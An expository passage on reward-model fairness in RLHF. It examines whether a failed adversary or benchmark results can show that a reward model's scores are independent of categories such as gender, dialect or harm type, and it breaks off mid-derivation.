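# Can finite adversarial testing guarantee that a learned reward model is independent of a category?

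## Reward models, categories and the claim of verified independence

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The score sometimes depends unintentionally on things such as the gender of a person in the text or the type of harm under discussion. A category is a label of this kind attached to an input. Several research groups have tried to remove this dependence through training, and a 2025 workshop paper, *GUARD*, describes the result as "verifiably category-independent". The phrase could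 mean that the model passed a test, or it could make the much stronger claim that someone proved something about every input the model might ever meet.

### How a reward model learns, and what its scores do

Training data come in triples: a prompt, the response that annotators preferred, and the response they rejected. Most reward models learn from these through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts ratings into win probabilities. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, give the version in common use. If r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l the score of the rejected one, then

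P(preferred response wins) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training minimises the loss −ln σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over all the pairs.

If the model gives 2.0 to the preferred answer and 1.0 to the rejected one, the difference is 1, the predicted win probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training step would push the scores towards the right order about 2.7 times as hard. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

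That freedom means the scores can depend on a category. A model might score the two answers to one type of prompt at 5 and 4, and the two answers to another type at 2 and 1. Every pair is in the right order, yet the rejected answer of the first type outscores the preferred answer of the second. Ouyang and colleagues call this reward unfairness. They found a marked case in an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. The scores had clearly different distributions in the two parts.

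The next stage trains the language model, usually with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximise the average score minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the original model (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two). At the optimum, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The rescaling cancels any offset shared by all the answers to a prompt, but not one that differs between them. The gap between prompt types that worries Ouyang and colleagues therefore does no harm at the exact optimum, though real training stops short of it.

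Suppose a user asks for a short story about a surgeon. The original model writes "she" half the time and "he" half the time, and the stories are equally good, but the reward model scores the "he" version one point higher. With β = 0.5, that point multiplies the odds of "he" by e², about 7.4, so the share of stories with a male surgeon rises from 50% to 88%, even though no annotator asked for this change.

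Reward models in use have preferences of this kind. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on Winogender, a set of sentence templates about occupations in which only the pronoun changes. Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded open reward models, scored the female version higher in 64 of 240 pairs, or 27% (converting their log-odds back to counts). Eurus-RM-7B scored it higher in 155. Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, identify the preference data as a likely source, since it may reflect societal biases and some groups supply far more of the labelers than others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez take the opposite leanings of Skywork-8B and Eurus-RM-7B as a sign that incidental differences between training runs matter too.

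### Training against an adversary

Deleting the category label from the input does not remove the dependence, because other features carry the same information. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, proposed to train a second network, the adversary, whose only job is to recover the category from the first network's output. They worked with predictors of income and of word analogies. For a reward model the same loop would run as follows:

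1. The reward model scores a batch of responses.
2. The adversary reads the scores and guesses the category of each input. Its weights then move so as to make its guesses better.
3. The reward model's weights move so as to predict human preferences better and, at the same time, to make the adversary's guesses worse.
4. The loop starts again with a new batch, and the adversary looks for whatever trace of the category is left.

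The third step is a penalty, which can reduce the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the reward model is trained to minimise its preference loss minus half the adversary's loss. If the adversary gives the correct one of two equally common categories a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22; if it can only guess, its loss is 0.69. Reducing the adversary to guessing therefore lowers the reward model's total loss by 0.24, provided its preference loss stays the same. The total still falls if the preference loss rises by less than 0.24, which is a large allowance given that the preference loss in the example above was 0.31. Zhang and colleagues also remove from the predictor's own gradient (the direction that most reduces its error) any component that would help the adversary. They do this before each update because the predictor can otherwise end up helping the adversary by accident.

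In one of their toy problems, the predictor's inputs were a protected variable r and a measurement u that correlates with r. Ordinary training gave both a positive weight, roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Training with the adversary gave 0.6u − 0.6r instead. The predictor still used r, but with a negative sign, which cancelled the information about r in u.

One test used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among people who did not, the unmodified model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5% of women and 9.2% of men. After adversarial training, these rates were 6.5% and 7.0%, closer partly because the model made more mistakes about women, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues also found the training hard to tune. It got stuck in poor solutions until they increased the weight of the penalty over time, and it diverged quickly with the wrong settings.

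Designs differ in the input they give the adversary. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the adversary receives the network's output, which for a reward model is the score. In *FairITR* (2026), a method for learning rules that assign people to treatments, it receives the network's hidden representation. The rationale is that this richer space leaves more room to remove sensitive information while keeping the information needed for the decision.

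### The claim

*GUARD* ("Guiding Unbiased Alignment through Reward Debiasing") applies this kind of loop to reward models. It aims to minimise the mutual information between scores and sensitive categories, which is the number of bits the score reveals about the category. It trains the reward model adversarially, in what it describes as a minimax game, and adds a curiosity bonus to the PPO stage to keep the language model's answers diverse. The abstract reports near-neutral bias on the stereotype datasets CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a smaller disparity after PPO on HH-RLHF, and fairness that "scales to" the 19 harm categories of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

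The paper comes from *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The organizers promised each submission at least two reviews, and the workshop kept no archival proceedings. No full text appears to be public. The abstract does not specify whether the adversary receives the score or an internal state, how powerful it is, or whether anyone trained a new adversary against the finished reward model. It also gives no figure for "near-neutral".

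A companion abstract, *Idea*, is subtitled "Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models" and refers to "invariance guarantees". It describes its experiments more modestly, as showing "improved fairness" across the 19 categories and demonstrating feasibility. It also lists the extension beyond discrete categories as an open challenge. A reward model can show improved fairness and reduced disparity while still depending substantially on the category.

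"Verifiably" probably means "checked by experiment", or perhaps "open to checking", since anyone with the scores and the labels can train an adversary and see how well it does. The abstract gives only experimental evidence and mentions no theorem. But in computer science "verified" often means that someone has proved a property for every permitted input, and a reader who sees the phrase alongside the companion's "guarantees" could easily understand it that way.

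### What the datasets measure

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a group. One sentence in each pair concerns a historically disadvantaged group in the United States, and the other concerns a contrasting advantaged group. Crowdworkers wrote the pairs, and five other workers checked each one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the nine kinds of bias the pairs cover: race or colour, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The survey also says that such short, isolated sentences capture little of the bias that depends on context.

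*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated candidate, either to fill a blank in a sentence or to follow a sentence. The unrelated candidate is used to check that a model ranks meaningful text above meaningless text (Öztürk, 2023, *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*).

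Both datasets are designed to test language models, which assign probabilities to text. To use them on a reward model, the tester has to decide which text is the prompt and which is the response. This choice can change the result, and the GUARD abstract does not describe it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez turned StereoSet into 2,123 pairs and found that InternLM2-7B, another open reward model, preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence in 59% of them. When they added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to 45%.

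A near-neutral total can also hide opposite preferences that nearly cancel. Skywork-8B preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence in 49% of those 2,123 pairs overall, but in 36% of the pairs about gender, 42% about profession, 57% about race and 60% about religion. GUARD's abstract gives no breakdown by bias type, so its result may hide a similar split. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that these two datasets cover only part of what people mean by bias, so even a neutral result for every bias type would be incomplete evidence.

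*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses "category" in another sense, to mean a type of harm. It labels 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for 19 such categories, including violence, privacy violation and cybercrime. Language models wrote most of the prompts, separately for each category, and human annotators worked with an AI system on the labels.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and Ji and colleagues report that their annotators did not always agree on which labels to apply. The dataset also grades harm at three levels of severity. If some categories contain more severe harm than others, a good reward model will score their harmful answers lower on average, so its scores will carry some information about the category. Complete independence is therefore not clearly desirable here,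 whereas a reward model's scores clearly should not depend on the pronoun in a story about a surgeon.

### Kinds of support

A reward model can be independent of a category even if no one has tested or proved its independence, and it can pass many tests without being independent. The support for claims of independence also varies greatly in strength.

Passing a test shows only how a reward model behaves on the items tested. For example, the reward model ArmoRM-8B preferred the female version in 122 of 240 Winogender pairs, which is close to an even split. The evidence in the GUARD abstract is also limited to the items tested.

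A statistical bound applies beyond the test items to the population they came from. For ArmoRM-8B, Ghazaryan and Dönmez give a 95% interval that corresponds to a preference rate between 45% and 57%. The bound holds only if the items are a fair sample of that population, which here means sentences built from similar templates. Among the five models they studied closely, ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

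A certificate bounds the dependence under stated assumptions, often about the training procedure as well as the sample. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model's training objective and offers provable certificates with adjustable slack. Zhang and colleagues likewise derive independence from the adversary's failure, provided that the adversary is the best possible. They concede in a footnote that the convexity conditions behind their convergence result do not hold for most neural networks.

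A proof starts from the model's weights or its design and covers every input in a stated set. It can be very short. If a filter replaces "he" and "she" with the same neutral token before the reward model reads the text, then two texts that differ only in those words must receive the same score, whatever the weights are. The proof does not cover a text that reveals a person's gender through a first name.

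## What it means for a score to be independent of a category

If a filter hides "he" and "she" from the reward model, swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. This doesn't guarantee that stories about men and stories about women get the same average score, because the stories may differ in other ways. People could call either insensitivity to swaps or equal averages "independence", and they could use the same word for at least three other properties.

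Some notation helps to separate them. Let X be an input (a prompt with a response), C its category and R = r(X) its score. Q is the quality of the response, and H(X) is the internal representation, the list of numbers from which the network computes the score. The inputs come from some distribution, such as the requests that users send in a given month. For any two categories a and b, the five properties are:

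- Equal group means: E[R | C = a] = E[R | C = b]. The average score is the same in both categories.
- Statistical independence: P(R ≤ t | C = a) = P(R ≤ t | C = b) for every number t. The whole distribution of scores is the same, so the score carries no information about the category and the mutual information I(R; C) is zero.
- Conditional independence given quality: P(R ≤ t | C = a, Q = q) = P(R ≤ t | C = b, Q = q) for every t and q. The distributions agree among responses of equal quality.
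- Counterfactual invariance: r(X(a)) = r(X(b)), where X(a) is the input as it would have been with category a and everything else unchanged. This has to hold for each input separately, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero.
- Independence of the representation: H(X) has the same distribution in both categories.

### Equal averages and equal distributions

Independence implies equal group means, since identical distributions have identical averages, but equal group means do not imply independence. Suppose a reward model gives responses in category A a score of −1 or +1 and responses in category B a score of −2 or +2, with all four scores equally likely. The average is 0 in both categories, yet anyone who sees the score can tell the category. The mutual information between score and category is one bit, the maximum for two equally common categories.

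This matters when the scores are used in training. With β = 1, the multiplier exp(score/β) averages (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.54 for category A in the spread example and (e² + 1/e²)/2 = 3.76 for category B. If half of the model's responses to a prompt were in category B before training, 71% would be afterwards. This shift happens even though the average scores are equal, because the exponential gives high scores far more weight than low ones. Full independence would prevent it, since identical distributions stay identical under any transformation of the score.

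Training on averages produces such cases in practice. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on census employment data with a penalty on the difference between its average predictions for men and for women. The averages came out almost equal, but the two distributions had different shapes. Comparing the share of each group above a single threshold can also miss a difference. In one of their toy examples, one group has predictions of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. Half of each group passes at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.6 nobody in the first group passes and half of the second group does. Han and colleagues propose measuring the area between the two distribution curves instead, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the spread example, the area between the cumulative curves is 1.

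*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO) defines demographic parity for reward models in a way that leaves the same gap between averages and distributions. The definition uses p, the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins, and parity holds if the average of p differs between any two groups by at most a tolerance γ. The paper states that this ensures that p is independent of the group, which is wrong even for γ = 0. If the numbers in the spread example are score differences, p is 0.27 or 0.73 in group A and 0.12 or 0.88 in group B, so the average is 0.5 in both groups but p still reveals the group. That model ranks half of its pairs wrongly, but a model that ranks every pair correctly can have the same problem. If p is 0.6 or 0.8 in one group and 0.55 or 0.85 in the other, the average is 0.7 in both and p again reveals the group.

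The statement would be true of a yes-or-no outcome Y that records only whether the model ranks a pair correctly, because the average of such an outcome determines its whole distribution. FARO starts from Y but replaces it with p, because Y gives no useful gradient for training. The paper describes this substitute as an upper bound on the true violation, but that does not hold in general either. Suppose p is 0.6 for every pair in one group, while in the other group it is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.3 for the rest. Both groups average 0.6, but the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and only half of them in the second.

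FARO's two other definitions also compare averages of p. Equalized odds normally means that predictions are independent of the group among cases with the same true outcome, but FARO conditions on Y, the model's own success or failure. Its "counterfactual fairness" compares groups among people who share a permitted attribute such as age, without changing any input, so it is a conditional form of equal group means. On census employment data, the parity constraint reduced the gap in averages from 0.037 for the Bayes baseline to 0.007. The paper's certificate also bounds gaps in averages.

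Independence of p would not imply independence of the scores either. Adding 5 to every score for prompts about one group leaves each p unchanged but makes the scores depend on the group.

### When quality differs between categories

Suppose that 80% of the responses in category A and 40% of those in category B are good, and that a reward model scores good responses 1 and bad ones 0. The score is independent of category given quality, but not overall, since a score of 1 is twice as common in A. A developer could equalise the rates at 60%, for example, by making the model give 0 to a quarter of the good responses in A and 1 to a third of the bad responses in B. The score would then depend on category among responses of equal quality. When there are two levels of quality and they occur at different rates in the two categories, the score can be independent of category both overall and given quality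 only if it is also independent of quality.

The conflict disappears if quality has the same distribution in every category. Then

P(R ≤ t | C) = Σ_q P(R ≤ t | Q = q) P(Q = q) = P(R ≤ t),

so conditional independence implies plain independence. The reverse still fails, because a model could favour category A among good responses and category B among bad ones, with the two preferences cancelling in the total.

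A reward model used for safety has to score harmful text lower, so making its score independent of the category "harmful" would make it useless. For types of harm, such as the 19 in PKU-SafeRLHF, it makes more sense to require independence given severity. This conditional independence is harder to test, and it relies on accurate severity grades. If the graders systematically overrate the severity of one type of harm, a reward model can meet the requirement and still repeat their error.

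### Changing the category of a single input

Suppose users say they are a 55-year-old woman or man and ask which cancer checks to discuss with a doctor. One response explains breast screening and another explains prostate tests. The reward model gives +1 to a response that fits the patient and −1 to one that does not. If each response appears equally often with each sex, the scores have the same distribution for women and men, so they are independent of sex. But changing the sex in any prompt flips the score, so the violation rate is 100%, even though a good reward model should behave this way.

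The same pattern would be a fault in other settings, such as when a model prefers formal stories about men and informal stories about women. A test of independence cannot detect it. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions implies any bound on how often a yes-or-no output stays the same when the category changes. One of their examples uses two fair coins and an output that is 1 exactly when the coins differ. The output is independent of the first coin, but turning that coin over always changes the output.

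Invariance does not imply plain independence either. The model that scores good responses 1 and bad ones 0 may ignore the category, but its scores still differ between categories because quality differs between them. Fawkes and Evans show that an invariant score is independent of the category after conditioning on a valid adjustment set, meaning variables that account for every non-causal link between category and score. If a tester assigns the category at random, there is no such link, so an invariant score must be independent of the category.

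Whether invariance is desirable depends on the question as well as the category. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 are based on treating all groups alike. They built eight benchmarks in which half the questions call for different treatment. Some of these questions are about law, such as which religious groups a synagogue may favour when it hires a director to plan its policies. Others are about values. In one scenario, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office. If the question is who failed to understand the discussion, nobody can tell, and the disability should make no difference. If the question is which assumption would do more harm, the benchmark's answer is the assumption about the man in the wheelchair, because it matches a stereotype.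 Wang and colleagues say that this answer expresses a value, which others may reject. A reward model whose scores stayed the same when the two men were swapped would be right about the first question and, on that value, wrong about the second.

### Independence inside the network

If H(X) has the same distribution in every category, so does any score that the network computes from H(X) alone. The score can also be independent of the category when H(X) is not, because the last layer can discard information. In the spread example, a last layer that outputs only the sign of the number would produce an independent score from a representation that still reveals the category. An independent representation also does not ensure counterfactual invariance, since it could consist of the single ±1 from the example about cancer checks.

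Published methods do not always distinguish independence of the representation from independence of the score. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe their penalty as acting on the latent representation, but their printed training objective compares the distributions of the rewards, which is a weaker requirement. They acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance they want. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) obtain invariance by adding causal assumptions. They assume that text comes from hidden variables and that an unwanted attribute such as length influences only some of them. A score that uses only the unaffected variables cannot respond to the attribute. Further assumptions make those variables recoverable from data.

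### Which statistical condition fits the data

Nobody can observe the same text with two different categories, except where someone constructs the second version. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore worked out which statistical conditions an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The answer depends on how the data arose:

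- If the label comes first and shapes the text, the prediction must be independent of the category given the label. A reviewer who decides on a star rating and then writes the review produces such data.
- If the text comes first and a common cause links category and label, the prediction must be independent of the category outright. Readers who vote on whether a review was helpful produce such data, provided that the link comes from something like the type of product.
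- If the text comes first but the link arises from the way someone selected the data, the prediction must be independent of the category given the label, provided that the link is purely spurious.

In preference data, the label can be based on the text or set before the text is written. Annotators who compare two finished responses base the label on the text. But *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, also contains pairs in which a strong model wrote one response and a weak model the other, with the strong model's response labelled as preferred in advance. Plain independence, which is equivalent to GUARD's target of zero mutual information, may therefore be the right condition for one part of a dataset and the wrong one for another.

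Penalizing the wrong form of dependence can be less effective than penalizing the right one, or even worse than using no penalty. Veitch and colleagues took product reviews, where the rating shapes the text, and added an artificial category by altering common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx". They then flipped the category and measured how many predictions changed. Penalizing dependence on the category given the rating reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. Penalizing dependence without conditioning on the rating reduced it to 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy. In another experiment, on real differences in sentiment, the penalty that did not match the structure of the data made the model more sensitive to changed adjectives than using no penalty. Even the matching condition is necessary but not sufficient for predictions to be unaffected by the category, and 1.4% of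 predictions in the first experiment still changed under the matching penalty.

### Changing only the category of a text

All of this assumes that someone can say what X(b) is when the text they have is X(a). For a word that names a group, a rule may be enough to produce X(b). In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) swap "female" for "male" and "she" for "he", adjust the grammar and leave the rest unchanged. They also labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether race or gender affects what a correct answer must contain, and they train for invariance only where race or gender does not affect it.

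Even with clean swaps, a score gap between a woman's prompt and a man's may be a harmless offset, because scores for different prompts share no common scale. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the responses to one prompt to fit the other, then scoring both sets under the same prompt. They also found that a Skywork reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The gap was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts, so a constant offset cannot explain all of it.

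Dialect can't be changed with such a simple swap, because it affects grammar, spelling and word choice throughout a text. Mire and colleagues tested whether 17 reward models prefer White Mainstream English to African American Language, using two sets of text pairs. In the first set, fixed rules for grammar and pronunciation converted the mainstream text of 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language. All 17 models preferred the mainstream version, with effects between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. The second set had 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets and their translations into mainstream English. On these, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no significant preference. The effect for SOLAR-10.7B was +0.47 on the first set and −0.65 on the second.

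Mire and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the tweets, which have no prompt and little resemblance to a chatbot's answers. The translations may also contribute. In an earlier validation, students who speak African American Language rated text produced by the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The translations are into African American Language in the first set and mostly into mainstream English in the second, so some models may score originals higher than translations. The rule-made pairs are still evidence that something in those texts lowers the score, but they do not isolate the effect of dialect.

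A language model asked to change one attribute of a text may change others too. If it corrects typos whenever it changes the sentiment of a review, comparing the original with the rewrite measures both effects together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting twice, changing the sentiment and then changing it back, and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment and adds 0.5 for corrected typos. A review that originally scores 1.0 scores 1.5 after the first rewrite and still 1.5 after the second, so the estimated effect of sentiment is correctly zero.

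The method is valid if the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction and if their contribution to the score simply adds to everything else. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions for the method to work and do not promise that they hold in a given case. The result is also an average. In the example about cancer checks, the average effect of sex is zero even though every score changes. The wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute, since "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" produce different rewrites.

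When the category is a topic or a type of harm, it is unclear what the counterfactual would be. An answer about tax fraud has no obvious counterpart about violence that is otherwise the same. Length is difficult too, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily produce the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response. The category can also affect quality. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. An invariant predictor has to ignore the extra detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if it is useful.

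Fawkes and Evans show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only features that the category does not influence. If the category influences every feature, the function must be constant. "Almost all" refers to a mathematical measure over possible models, and engineers can deliberately build exceptions. But the result explains why exact invariance to a dialect could remove most of the information a reward model has about a text, while exact invariance to a pronoun removes little.

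### What a claim has to state

To be checkable, a claim of independence must specify the notion of independence, including whether it concerns the score, the preference probability or the representation. It must also specify the category and how inputs are labeled. On the human-written texts, for example, Mire and colleagues found that six models preferred mainstream English when they compared the two texts in each pair. When they instead used a classifier to estimate how strongly each text resembled African American Language, nine models gave lower scores to texts with a stronger resemblance. The claim must also specify how inputs are grouped. *Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts response lengths into bins and compares the bins, so the score can still rise with length inside each bin.

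A claim of independence must specify the input distribution because most of these properties depend on both the model and the inputs. In the cancer-check example, the scores are independent of sex as long as each response appears equally often with each sex. If 80% of the women's prompts came with the breast-screening response and nothing changed for men, women's inputs would score +1 in 80% of cases and men's in 50%. The scores would then depend on sex, even though the reward model had not changed. Counterfactual invariance does not depend on such proportions, but a claim of it must still specify the set of inputs and how they are changed.

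Finally, the claim needs a tolerance, because a trained network is unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly. A score difference of 0.1 between two responses to the same prompt moves the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%, but if later training uses β = 0.05, it shifts the odds between those responses as much as the one-point preference did in the surgeon example. A complete claim might therefore be that, among pairs that differ only in "he" and "she" and are drawn evenly from a named set of templates, at most 1% have scores that differ by more than 0.01.

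## What a defeated adversary shows

If a score is independent of a category, no adversary can use the score to predict the category better than by guessing. Developers usually test only whether one adversary they trained can do so. A short calculation shows how strongly the score can still depend on the category when that adversary does no better than guessing.

### The bound that an adversary provides

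Let q(c|r) be the probability that the adversary gives to category c after reading the score r. Its loss is the cross-entropy L(q) = −E[log₂ q(C|R)], measured in bits. An adversary that ignores the score and always reports how common each category is has a loss of Ent(C), the entropy of the category. For two equally common categories this is 1 bit. The lowest loss any adversary could reach is Ent(C|R), and it would have to report the true probabilities p(c|r) to get there. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

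I(R; C) = Ent(C) − Ent(C|R).

A real adversary's probabilities are partly wrong, and these errors raise its loss above the minimum by

D(q) = E[log₂ p(C|R) − log₂ q(C|R)].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's, averaged over the scores. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the adversary's probabilities are correct. Since L(q) = Ent(C|R) + D(q), substitution gives

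I(R; C) = Ent(C) − L(q) + D(q) ≥ Ent(C) − L(q).

A tester can measure Ent(C) and L(q) but not D(q), because nobody knows the true probabilities. If the adversary's loss is 0.7 bits on two equally common categories, the score carries at least 0.3 bits about the category. If the adversary is at chance, its loss is 1 bit and the lower bound is 0 bits, which was certain before the test because mutual information is never negative.

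In the spread example, where category A scores −1 or +1 and category B scores −2 or +2, the score carries a full bit of information about the category. Suppose a logistic adversary predicts B with probability σ(wr + b). Each category's scores are symmetric around zero, so w and −w give the same loss, and because the loss is convex, w = 0 does at least as well as either. The best such adversary therefore gives both categories a probability of 0.5 whatever the score is, and the bound is zero. For the same reward model, r² is 1 in category A and 4 in category B. A logistic adversary that receives r² instead of r can use σ(4(r² − 2.5)), which gives the correct category a probability of 0.998 and raises the bound to 0.996 bits.

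The adversary's training objective also matters. The rule "predict B if the score is above 1.5" is right 75% of the time, and a logistic adversary with a very large w could reproduce it. But cross-entropy penalizes this rule heavily, because the rule would be confidently wrong about every input that scores −2. So an adversary can end up at chance even though different weights would let it predict the category fairly well.

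Many reports give the adversary's accuracy instead of its loss. For two equally common categories, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the best possible adversary is right only half the time, TV is zero and the score is independent of the category. When the categories aren't equally common, the score can carry information about the category without improving the best possible accuracy. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to B and the rest to A, and half of all inputs get a high score, including every input in B. Guessing A every time is the best strategy with or without the score, and it is right 90% of the time. Yet a low score rules out B, and the score carries 0.11 bits of information about the category.

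### The missing premise

The argument from a failed adversary to an independent score has four steps:

1. On inputs from a stated distribution, the adversary's loss was close to Ent(C).
2. No other function of the score would have a much lower loss.
3. The lowest possible loss, Ent(C|R), is therefore close to Ent(C).
4. The mutual information is therefore close to zero, and the score is nearly independent of the category on that distribution.

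The test supports step 1, apart from sampling error, and steps 3 and 4 follow by arithmetic. Step 2, which usually goes unstated, is in effect the claim that D(q) is small, and the adversary's failure does not support it. If someone could show that D(q) is at most 0.02 bits, a chance-level adversary would prove that the score carries at most 0.02 bits of information about the category. But calculating D(q) directly requires Ent(C|R), which would give the mutual information without an adversary.

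The premise can fail because the adversary's design cannot express the right function, as with the logistic adversary on the raw score, or because training doesn't find that function. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that most adversarial methods give the adversary only one or a few gradient steps between updates of the main network. They also identify a more basic problem, which is that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on mutual information, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. This problem would also apply to GUARD if it estimates mutual information through its adversary.

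Adversarial training also gives a reason to doubt the premise. The main network's loss falls whenever the adversary's loss rises. The network can raise the adversary's loss by discarding information about the category or by keeping it in a form that this particular adversary cannot use. Either could explain why an adversary stays at chance throughout training.

### What new attackers recovered

Researchers can tell these apart by freezing the main network and training a new adversary on it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with tweet classifiers in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. One classifier predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, using emojis as labels, and others predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user. The hidden attributes were the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location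 and words, so they are really labels for African-American English and Standard American English.

The main network compressed each tweet into a vector of numbers, which an adversary took as input during training. Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The adversary's accuracy ended up around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained an "attacker" with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

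| Main task | Attribute | New attacker, ordinary training | New attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information, but between 41% and 84% of the attacker's advantage over guessing remained, with the largest share remaining for gender. An accuracy of 63.1% on two balanced categories implies at least 0.05 bits of mutual information. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race test on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

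They also tried to strengthen the adversary during training by enlarging its hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units while the attacker kept 300, giving its loss more weight, and using several adversaries at once. These changes helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. Loss weights above 5 made the main task so unstable that its accuracy stayed at 50%. Restarting the adversary at intervals, adding layers to it, and adding random noise to the vectors did not improve the results further.

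These attackers read the network's internal vector, not its final output. The results therefore show that the vector was not independent of race, gender or age, but they don't show whether the predictions depended on those categories.

Gupta and colleagues recovered hidden information in an even simpler way. They examined two adversarial methods whose developers had reported removing almost all gender information from census data. A classifier with the same architecture as the training adversary could not predict gender from the resulting representations. But a classifier of the same kind could do so after Gupta and colleagues applied standard scaling, which subtracts the average of each number in the representation and divides by its standard deviation. Building a similar normalisation into the adversary during training made little difference.

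Scaling adds no information, because it is reversible. It also doesn't let the classifier express any new functions, since the first layer could do the same multiplication and subtraction. The original adversary was therefore capable of predicting gender, but its training failed to find the right weights. A tester who had checked only that the adversary was large enough would have missed this training failure.

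The results of a third adversarial method, LAFTR, depended on the choice of classifier. Gupta and colleagues scored each method on the combinations of accuracy and equal selection rates it made possible, with a maximum of 1. On the census data, LAFTR scored 0.264 when a support vector machine made the final decisions and 0.089 when a random forest did. Their own method, which uses no adversary, scored between 0.246 and 0.327 across five classifiers.

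### Limiting the information from above

An upper bound on mutual information would be far more useful than a failed adversary. Gupta and colleagues prove that if a representation carries little information about a two-valued category, no decision based on that representation alone can select the two groups at very different rates. The result holds for classifiers of any kind or size, because computing on the representation cannot add information about the category.

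For two equally common groups, their formula is approximately I ≥ Δ²/8, where Δ is the difference between the selection rates and I is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If the representation carries 0.01 bits, the rates can differ by at most about 24 percentage points. One step of the proof is loose by a factor of two, and tightening it reduces the limit to about 12 points. No better limit is possible, because a decision that selects 56% of one group and 44% of the other reveals about 0.01 bits. A seemingly negligible amount of information can therefore permit a substantial difference in treatment.

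To get an upper bound, Gupta and colleagues use the identity

I(Z; C) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | C),

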